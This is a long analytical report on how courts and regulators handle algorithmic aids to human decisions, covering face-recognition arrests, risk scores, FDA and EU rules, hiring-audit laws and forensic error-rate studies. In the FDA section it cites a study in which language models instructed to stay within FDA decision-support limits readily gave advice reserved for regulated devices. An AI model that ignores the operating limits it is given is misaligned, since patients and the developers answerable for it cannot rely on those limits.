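Kilmer asked the court to dismiss Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution, citing qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have followed if the detective had "painted a full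 picture" of how he identified Osorio.

The indictment did not prevent scrutiny of the case, though it might have. In the Sixth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes Kentucky's, an indictment normally establishes that there was probable cause to prosecute. *King v. Harwood* (2017), a decision by the circuit's appeals court, created an exception for cases in which an officer's false statements or material omissions set the prosecution in motion. Without this exception, a detective could leave the face match out of the file, obtain an indictment from grand jurors who had never heard of it, and then cite the indictment as proof that the arrest was sound.

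At this stage a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he may yet show that he investigated more than Osorio alleges. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge, and an appeals court could disagree about immunity. The decision doesn't settle how much corroboration is enough. An officer with a very accurate tool and no other evidence would fail Meredith's test, while one with a poor tool and a little supporting evidence might pass it.

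ID Tech also mentions a New Jersey bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Maryland already has such a law. Since October 2024, a match there cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and police need additional, independently obtained evidence. Rules like these require more evidence but not a measured error rate. They are probably easier for a judge with three minutes to apply, provided the officer discloses using the software.

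### Guilty pleas and the example of field drug tests

The Supreme Court noted in *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012) that guilty pleas produced 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. Nearly everyone convicted therefore gave up a trial, and usually any hearing on whether the evidence was admissible. Pleading guilty can be rational for an innocent person who is offered a sentence of a few weeks but risks years in prison at trial, and Nijeer Parks considered doing so.

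Nobody has measured how many people plead guilty after a mistaken face match. Field drug tests offer a useful comparison, because a laboratory can later establish whether the first result was right. An officer drops a suspicious substance into a pouch of chemicals and watches for a color change. One common test uses cobalt thiocyanate, which turns blue in the presence of cocaine but also with dozens of legal substances, including some medicines and household cleaners. Chemists call such a test presumptive. It has the same official status as a face match, in that it indicates that a drug may be present, and a laboratory is supposed to confirm the result with a more specific method.

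The laboratory test that is meant to confirm a color test often never happens. The Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school surveyed police agencies, prosecutors and laboratories for *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* (2024). Nearly 90 percent of responding prosecutors said their offices accepted guilty pleas without a laboratory result. About two-thirds of the laboratories reported that nobody asked them to test the sample once the defendant had pleaded guilty. The prosecution would normally need a laboratory result at trial, so these defendants miss the check that is supposed to make the color test safe to use.

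The center estimated that police use these tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, roughly half the national total, and that about 30,000 of those arrests involve people who had no illegal drugs. The first number combines the survey with national arrest statistics. The second also needs an error rate, and the center acknowledged that the true rate is unknown. Dividing 30,000 by 773,000 gives an implied rate of about 4 percent. The result moves in proportion to this rate:

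| If this share of the arrests rests on a wrong result | Wrongful arrests a year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 7,700 |
| 4 percent | about 31,000 |
| 10 percent | about 77,000 |

This estimate is good enough to show that the problem affects thousands of people. But it depends too heavily on one poorly known number to show whether one brand of test is better than another, or whether a particular department should stop using the tests.

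The evidence from Harris County is firmer, although it comes from a single place. The county's laboratory kept testing samples after defendants had pleaded guilty, and sometimes found no illegal drug. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 100 people there who pleaded guilty to drug crimes and were later cleared in court. *How a $2 Roadside Drug Test Sends Innocent People to Jail* (2016), by the journalists Ryan Gabrielson and Topher Sanders, describes one such case. Houston police stopped a car in which Amy Albritton was traveling and found a white crumb on the floor. A field test indicated cocaine. Albritton faced a possible prison sentence and accepted a deal for 45 days in jail. Months later the laboratory tested the crumb and found it was not an illegal drug.

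Harris County's field tests were probably not uniquely bad. Its exonerations stand out mainly because somebody checked old samples, and a county that throws away its samples after a plea will record no errors of this kind. The dozen or so known wrongful arrests from face recognition may likewise be an undercount, since errors that nobody checks for go unrecorded.

Face matches are harder to confirm than drug tests. A laboratory can test a white powder at modest cost and give a nearly certain answer. No equivalent test exists for a blurred face, so a detective who wants to confirm a match has to look for bank records, phone data or an alibi. If the justice system often skips the laboratory test, there is little reason to expect it to carry out this more expensive and less certain search.

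### What happens at trial

The few defendants who reach trial still have to persuade a court to examine the lead. In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland appeals court said that reliability "does not matter" because the computer's identification is not evidence in court. "It is simply a guide to put the investigator on the ..." the court wrote, as quoted by Rouse.

This reasoning is sound if the later evidence is enough to prove the case without the match. Suppose a face search leads police to a man, they find the victim's stolen watch in his home, and his fingerprints are on the broken window. The software's accuracy hardly matters at trial, just as it would hardly matter whether an anonymous caller had guessed, because the prosecution can prove its case from the watch and the fingerprints.

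The argument is weaker when the later evidence depends on the match, as the lineup identification of Porcha Woodruff did. *Geiger* also addresses only what a jury may hear, so treating the lead's reliability as irrelevant at trial does not show that it was irrelevant earlier. Police may have needed a warrant to search the man's home, and the strength of the lead would matter a great deal to a judge deciding whether there was probable cause.

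In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida case, undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a stranger and photographed him with a phone. They could not identify him, so a police analyst ran a face search and sent them a picture of Willie Lynch. The officers then said that Lynch was the seller. Lynch argued that they had the wrong man and that the prosecution should have given him the other faces the search had returned.

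Lynch's claim relied on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the defendant if it might have changed the outcome. The appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that he had not shown that the other people on the list looked like him, and so had not shown that their pictures would have helped. The jurors had also been able to compare the officers' photograph with Lynch himself.

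The last point has some force, since the jury did not have to rely on the software. But Lynch could hardly describe a resemblance in pictures the state had not given him. The court required him to prove that the list mattered before he could see it. A New Jersey appeals court favored broader disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023).

These are rare cases because most defendants never learn enough to bring one. Witness-washing, as Rouse describes it, keeps the search hidden in three steps:

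1. The police use an algorithmic tool.
2. They feed its result into a human decision, such as a witness's choice from a lineup.
3. The prosecution presents the outcome as a purely human decision and does not mention the tool.

Each step from the match to the trial can look proper to the person who takes it. The detective has followed the rule that a match is only a lead, the witness has honestly picked a face, and the prosecutor has presented a witness who can be cross-examined. The defense can question that witness about lighting, distance and memory, but it can't ask how the defendant's picture got into the lineup if it has no reason to suspect that software put it there.

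Rouse compares face recognition with older techniques. American police adopted fingerprint identification around 1904, and an appeals court examined its reliability in 1911. DNA profiling arrived in 1987, and within two years a New York court had held a 12-week hearing on it that filled about 5,000 pages of transcript. Face recognition had gone through nothing comparable by 2025. Prosecutors had to defend fingerprinting and DNA profiling because they wanted to show the results to juries, but with face recognition they can present a live witness instead of the match.

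The older hearings did not always keep out bad science. Courts admitted bite mark comparisons, for example, which later proved to have no sound scientific basis, and Rouse accepts that judges have often screened the prosecution's science poorly. But a hearing at least leaves a record of what the method's defenders claimed, which critics can later check.

Witness-washing also doesn't require an intention to deceive. Rouse estimates that tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year involve face recognition, and it would be surprising if police in all of them were hiding the software on purpose. Many may believe that a lead doesn't belong in the case file because their own policy doesn't count it as evidence, but leaving it out has the same effect on the defendant as hiding it deliberately.

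### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the federal drafting committee published a version of Rule 707 for comment. This version applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, and it exempted simple scientific instruments.

Furman reports that the comments were mixed. A few people thought the committee was acting too early, because no real problem had appeared. Many others, including the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted the rule to require notice to the other side, and some wanted it to set its own requirements instead of linking to Rule 702. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI results should ever be admissible without an expert to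 explain them.

The committee's redraft of May 2026 adopted several of these suggestions. Besides making an expert the normal route to admission, it replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and added a notice requirement. The accompanying note suggests what a judge should usually look at:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
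- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works

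The note says that when nobody can explain a system, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been proved, unless an expert can describe how the developer trained it and show, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. It seems right to put evidence of accuracy ahead of explanation. A judge could learn how often a face recognition model picks the wrong person from a dark image by looking at a good test on dark images, but not from a clear explanation of how the model calculates similarity.

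The redraft would need another round of public comment before going further. Instead of starting one, the committee planned to have specialists in AI and law examine the draft at its fall meeting and use their advice to decide whether any rule was necessary.

Rule 707 would not apply to warrants, grand juries or bail, even if the committee deleted "presented at trial" from its title, because Rule 1101(d) exempts those proceedings from the evidence rules. At trial, it would apply only when a party offered an AI system's output as evidence. If a prosecutor instead called a witness who had identified the defendant in a lineup, the evidence would be the witness's memory, and the rule would not cover the AI match that led to the lineup. To cover that match, rulemakers would have to amend Rule 1101(d), or legislators would have to regulate warrants and disclosure directly, as Maryland has begun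 to do.

An agency can still use the committee's list. A police department choosing a face recognition system could ask the vendor for the same information on validation, records and independent testing before any officer runs a search, and it wouldn't need a court's permission to ask.

### Risk scores at sentencing

At sentencing the evidence rules again do not apply, but due process forbids judges to sentence someone on materially false information. The federal sentencing guidelines also require information to have "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy." This test is much looser than Rule 702 and does not call for an error rate, but it gives a defendant a ground for objection.

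The best-known challenge to an algorithm at this stage is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit further crimes. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison.

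Loomis argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of the scores because the company treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret. He also objected that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool considered sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score, and that the trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

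The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
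- Some studies have raised concerns that the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's own population.
- Its developers designed it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

These disclosures are unusually candid. The fourth is an admission that the state was using the tool without having tested it on the people it was scoring. Under Rule 707's draft note, that gap would be a reason to doubt that the result was admissible. The Wisconsin court still let judges read the scores, as long as they also read the warning.

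It is hard to verify that a judge has obeyed the limits. A judge who reads "high risk" and then imposes a long sentence can sincerely say that the offense alone justified it, as the judge in Loomis's case did, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score. The warnings help little because they give reasons for caution but no error rate, so even a careful judge cannot tell from them how far to discount the score.

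## Regulations that turn on whether a human makes the decision

Outside criminal justice, some laws require a developer or user to test a tool, document it or tell people about it, but often only if the tool makes the decision or strongly influences it. Legislatures word this condition differently, and the developer or user usually makes the first judgment about whether a tool meets it.

### Medical software and the FDA

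In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Unless the risk is low, the developer normally has to give the agency evidence of safety and performance before selling the software. The developer must also run a quality system and report serious injuries. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a device, which exempted it from all these duties.

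The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet four criteria, restated here from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyze medical images, the raw signals of laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
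3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

Criterion 4 separates advising from deciding based on the developer's intention and what the software shows the doctor. Nobody has to measure how often doctors depart from the recommendation. The developer can apply all four criteria without asking the FDA, although the agency may later conclude the product is an unauthorized device.

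The FDA's September 2022 guidance left little room for the exemption. The guidance was much narrower than the agency's 2019 draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Software failed criterion 3 if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported urgent decisions. The lawyer Brad Thompson objected that Congress had put no limit on urgent decisions in the statute, and that the FDA's limit hampered both developers and physicians (BioWorld, *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The FDA set the limit because, in its view, a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis for the software's recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

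The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, and its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Software that gives a single answer still fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The guidance illustrates the new line with pairs of similar products:

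| The FDA does not intend to regulate software that | The FDA still intends to regulate software that |
|---|---|
| predicts the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
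| estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many of the earlier policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, saw a push toward deregulation and worried that risk scores could harm patients if not properly validated. The change is large for risk scores, at least, because the 2022 guidance treated software that scored a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that the FDA has left the boundary vague, so developers know that predicting 24 hours ahead is too soon to escape review,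 but not how far ahead would be enough.

Some warning systems are still regulated as devices under the revision. In slides from March 2026, the FDA's Faruq and Deoras (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*) say that software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. Hospitals had already adopted the Epic sepsis model, which produces such alerts, without FDA clearance.

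The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software meet criterion 4 by describing their data and validation results, so that doctors can judge how well the software would work on their own patients. This is good advice, but it is not binding, and no regulator checks the results before sale. A developer that has run no validation study may have trouble claiming the exemption if the FDA investigates, but a hospital that buys the product can't assume that the FDA has reviewed it.

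Critics of the exemption often cite NarxCare, a proprietary score that prescribers use to judge a patient's risk of opioid misuse. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes growing reports of doctors refusing pain treatment because of such scores, which have bypassed premarket review. The reports don't give an error rate, but they raise doubts about whether the scores meet criterion 4, because a doctor can hardly review the basis of a score whose formula is a trade secret.

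Language models raise a similar problem. According to *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, they cannot meet criterion 4, because a doctor cannot inspect the model's calculation and its explanation is more output that may also be wrong. This is a plausible reading of the statute, but the FDA's guidance is less strict. It recommends a plain-language summary of the general approach, such as "AI/ML techniques", along with the data and validation results.

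It may also be hard to keep a chatbot exempt. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules and found that they readily gave the kind of advice that only a device may give. Some of that advice may have been correct, and models have changed a great deal since, but the result shows that a developer can't rely on instructions alone. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that would grade generative AI partly by how independently it acts. The paper proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

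European device law makes it harder for advisory software to avoid regulation than American law does. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is a Class IIa device by default, one step above the lowest risk class, and moves higher if a wrong decision could do serious harm. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds a weakness in how the law distinguishes informing a decision from driving it. The law relies on the developer's stated purpose, but a tool's real influence depends on how doctors behave. The American exemption has the same weakness.

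### The EU AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it serves a purpose on a list called Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and many police uses. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making," and fits at least one of four descriptions:

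- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating a file.

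An exemption removes the duties that would require a developer to show that its system works. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the quality of its training data, keep technical records, design it so that people can oversee it, and state its level of accuracy in the instructions. The developer must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, but may carry it out itself for most uses on the list.

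The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Most scores that rank individuals fit that definition, so a benefits office that buys software to rank claimants by their risk of fraud can't claim the exemption by calling the ranking preparatory. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for tools that process documents rather than evaluate people.

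Developers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption, as the law firm Freshfields explains. More than 100 civil society groups urged legislators in 2023 to drop the exemption for this reason. Legislators kept it because they did not want to apply the full duties to tools that add little risk. A developer that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give its assessment to national authorities on request.

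The European Commission tried to limit abuse by stating in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the four conditions "should be interpreted narrowly," LexBlog reports. A developer also could not split a scoring system into harmless-looking parts, because regulators would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influenced a decision about someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026).

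None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved their start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators kept a shorter form of registration for systems that claim the exemption, although the Commission had proposed abolishing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability."

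Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification from the kind of face search described earlier before anyone acts on it. There is an exception where EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police. A second examiner might notice a careless mistake by the first but could still be fooled by a close lookalike.

### The *SCHUFA* judgment

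The text of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets a narrower test. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on either of those exceptions must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

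On a literal reading, a lender can escape Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. The agency that supplied the credit score escapes too, because it never decides on a loan. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, for information about the score and for the removal of data that the applicant said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions.

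The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender generally wouldn't know. The agency would know but would have no duty to explain. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the organization that can explain it and correct its errors.

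The test's weakness is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. The same score could be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, and the Court set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly." Companies must first apply the test themselves, and data protection authorities and courts can overrule them.

The judgment doesn't set a standard of accuracy either. The GDPR's preamble calls for suitable statistical methods and steps to minimize errors, but the regulation does not require an agency to publish an error rate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that kept the word "solely."

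### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore doesn't cover a score that counts exactly as much as the interview.

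The employer decides whether its tool meets the definition. If it does, an independent auditor must have examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races but doesn't have to check whether it picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants at random would do well.

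The law has been in force since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no scoring tool, has concluded that a person makes the decision, or is breaking the law. The paper's title refers to this difficulty.

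The state comptroller had more access and reached a harsher conclusion in December 2025, calling the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17. The auditors also found that the department had trouble spotting violations when employers had disclosed nothing, and that applicants often didn't know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better inspections would help, but an employer can still avoid the audit the law requires by giving the software's score slightly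 less weight.

### California and Colorado

An early draft of regulations from California's privacy agency covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which included using an output as a key factor. Businesses objected to the breadth and cost, and the final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business decides without human involvement.

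Under the agency's definition of human involvement, the person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "accept" without opening the file doesn't meet this definition. The business first judges whether its own staff meet it, and the agency or the state attorney general can challenge that judgment.

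The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the duties for automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. They must then tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a result and, with exceptions, let people opt out. One exception for hiring applies only if the tool works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives the employer a reason to test it. None of these requirements apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision.

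The employment rules from California's civil rights regulators, in force since October 2025, are broader and apply to software that "facilitates" a human decision as well as software that makes one. An employer whose tool only advises its recruiters can therefore fall outside the privacy rules on automated decisions but still be liable if the tool discriminates.

Colorado has kept a broad test for which AI tools its law covers but has greatly reduced the duties that come with coverage. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to carry out annual impact assessments. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, before the old law had taken effect. The new law covers automated technology that a company uses to "materially influence a consequential decision" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), so a tool can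 be covered even if a person makes the decision.

Companies with a covered tool will have to notify consumers, give further information after an adverse decision and keep records, but the law no longer requires impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law has special provisions for insurers, lenders, health care organizations and FDA-regulated devices (Holland & Knight, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

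Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, which also led the Trump administration to try to override state AI laws. Impact assessments cost money, and a small company may learn little from writing one. But the notices that replaced them will only inform rejected applicants that software played a part, without establishing whether it was right. Because the law doesn't require an accuracy test, a business that correctly claims to be outside it avoids only paperwork and disclosure.

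### Military targeting support

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether international law would prohibit any new "weapon, means or method of warfare." The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The law is unsettled on whether these reviews must cover software that recommends targets, since the software fires nothing and a military can classify it as an intelligence tool. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for including it because it affects decisions to attack. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person marked by a system called Lavender, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence,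 and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If that is accurate, it supports treating the software as an aid, but there is still a need to know how often the aid is wrong. A state that reviews such software may examine only whether its use would be lawful, without measuring its error rate on the people it would assess.

### A score that a clerk follows in 97 cases out of 100

The table applies each test to a hypothetical score that gives each loan applicant a pass or a fail. A clerk who also has the application file follows the result in 97 cases out of 100. For New York City, the score is for job applicants instead. The table leaves aside the special provisions for lenders in American law.

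| Test | Does it cover the score? | What coverage requires on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" (GDPR Article 22, read literally) | Probably not, if the clerk really reviews each file | Steps to minimize errors, but no set error rate |
| "Draws strongly" (*SCHUFA*) | Probably, if a fail nearly always leads to refusal | The same |
| "Substantially replace" (California's privacy rules) | Only if the clerk's review fails the definition of human involvement | No set error rate |
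| "Substantially assist or replace" (New York City) | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | A yearly comparison of selection rates by sex and race |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado) | Probably, if the score changes many decisions | No accuracy test |
| "Materially influencing" (EU AI Act) | Yes, because credit scoring is on the list and the score profiles people | From December 2027, testing before sale and a stated level of accuracy |

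The FDA's exemption would not apply to loan software. For medical software, a doctor following the treatment recommendation 97 times in 100 would also not settle whether the software is exempt. That depends on whether the developer intended the doctor to rely primarily on the software, and whether it gave the doctor a way to review the basis for the recommendations.

Under *SCHUFA*, it matters which cases the clerk decides differently from the software. Suppose the software fails 200 of 1,000 applicants and the clerk disagrees with it 30 times, so that they agree 97 percent of the time. If the clerk approves 30 people whom the software failed, 170 of the 200 fails, or 85 percent, lead to refusal. If the clerk instead refuses 30 people whom the software passed, every fail leads to refusal. A court looking at the effect of a bad score could see these as quite different situations.

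"Materially influence" is better suited to the comparison described earlier, in which some clerks decide without seeing the software's result. If those clerks would have agreed with the software in 95 cases out of 100, the software may be changing as few as 2 decisions in every 100. If they would have agreed in only 60, it is changing at least 37. Neither the company nor the Colorado attorney general can tell which is the case from the 97 percent agreement rate alone.

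How often a clerk follows the software matters least in California. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions don't cover the software if the clerk understands the score, studies every file and has the power to disagree, even if the clerk follows the score every time. The rules do apply if the clerk approves results without reading them, even if a supervisor's spot checks reverse three in 100.

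## Testing how often the tool is wrong

Laws that depend on human involvement rarely require anyone to measure a tool's error rate, so a buyer or an auditor usually has to obtain it. If nobody does, an untested method can stay in use for decades. For most of the twentieth century, forensic examiners told American juries that they could trace a bullet to one gun or a bite to one set of teeth, although hardly anyone had properly tested how often they were right.

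### What went wrong in pattern-matching forensics

DNA analysis incidentally provided the first large check on these examiners. By the 1990s it was reliable enough to test old convictions, and by 2016 it had cleared 342 people, according to PCAST, President Obama's council of science advisers. Many had gone to prison partly because an examiner had told the jury, with unjustified certainty, that similar hairs, bullets or bite marks pointed to the defendant.

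Congress ordered a wider review, and the resulting National Academy of Sciences report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), covered most of the forensic methods in use. In a passage that the Death Penalty Information Center quotes, it concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any method except DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to one person or source with high certainty. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several of the methods again in 2016.

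| Method | National Academy of Sciences, 2009 | PCAST, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | No scientific basis for picking out one person to the exclusion of all others | Few studies, with false positive rates typically above 10 percent; examiners could not even agree on which injuries were human bites |
| Hair under a microscope | No scientific support for identifying an individual without DNA | DNA showed that 9 of 80 apparent matches at the FBI (11 percent) came from different people |
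| Firearms | Too few studies to know how reliable the comparisons are | One suitable study, with about 1 false identification in 66 conclusive comparisons of different guns; at least one more study needed |
| Fingerprints | Claims of a zero error rate are not plausible | Foundationally valid, but the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 by one study and 1 in 18 by another |

PCAST thought bite mark comparison was so unpromising that it advised against spending much money to improve it. Part of the problem with hair comparison was examiners' testimony in court. Early results from the FBI's review of its old cases showed that its examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the trials in which they testified against a defendant.

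Examiners had defended their methods by pointing to long experience and a century of acceptance by the courts. In 2009 the chief of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner would "rarely if ever" make a false identification. But examiners can't learn their error rate from casework, because nobody tells them the right answer afterward. If a mistaken match helps to convict someone, the examiner will probably remember it as a success. A detective who makes arrests from face matches gets no better feedback. Acceptance by the courts added little evidence of accuracy, since judges often relied on earlier rulings, which had relied on examiners' assurances.

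### Fingerprints and firearms in black-box studies

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners or systems samples whose true answers the researchers know, then count the errors. They don't need to understand how an examiner reaches an answer, so the design is equally suitable for software that nobody can explain.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the first large test of fingerprint examiners, run by the FBI and the research company Noblis. The researchers recruited 169 practicing examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave at crime scenes, and a print taken under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 pairs came from different fingers, and the researchers made them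 deliberately hard by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for close lookalikes.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or 0.1 percent. PCAST's figure of 1 in 306 is higher because it leaves out inconclusive answers and uses the upper end of the statistical uncertainty. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of comparisons of the same finger. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six.

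The study also tested whether experience and confidence can substitute for a measured error rate. Eighty-five percent of the examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match, yet 65 percent said they were not aware of having done so since their training. Length of experience was not significantly correlated with accuracy. Examiners rated only two of the six false matches as difficult.

Examiners could also answer that a comparison was inconclusive but the prints had some corresponding features. Following up on these weaker answers could have produced many extra leads, but only 80.6 percent of them involved prints from the same finger, compared with 99.8 percent of declared matches. An agency that accepts weaker matches because they are "only leads" should therefore expect more of them to be wrong, and it needs to measure their error rate separately.

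*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) repeated the exercise with a larger and more modern FBI database. It reports that 156 examiners made false matches in 0.2 percent of their responses to pairs from different fingers. The researchers saw no increase in false matches, though they had worried that a better search engine would cause more by finding more convincing lookalikes. One examiner made most of the false matches.

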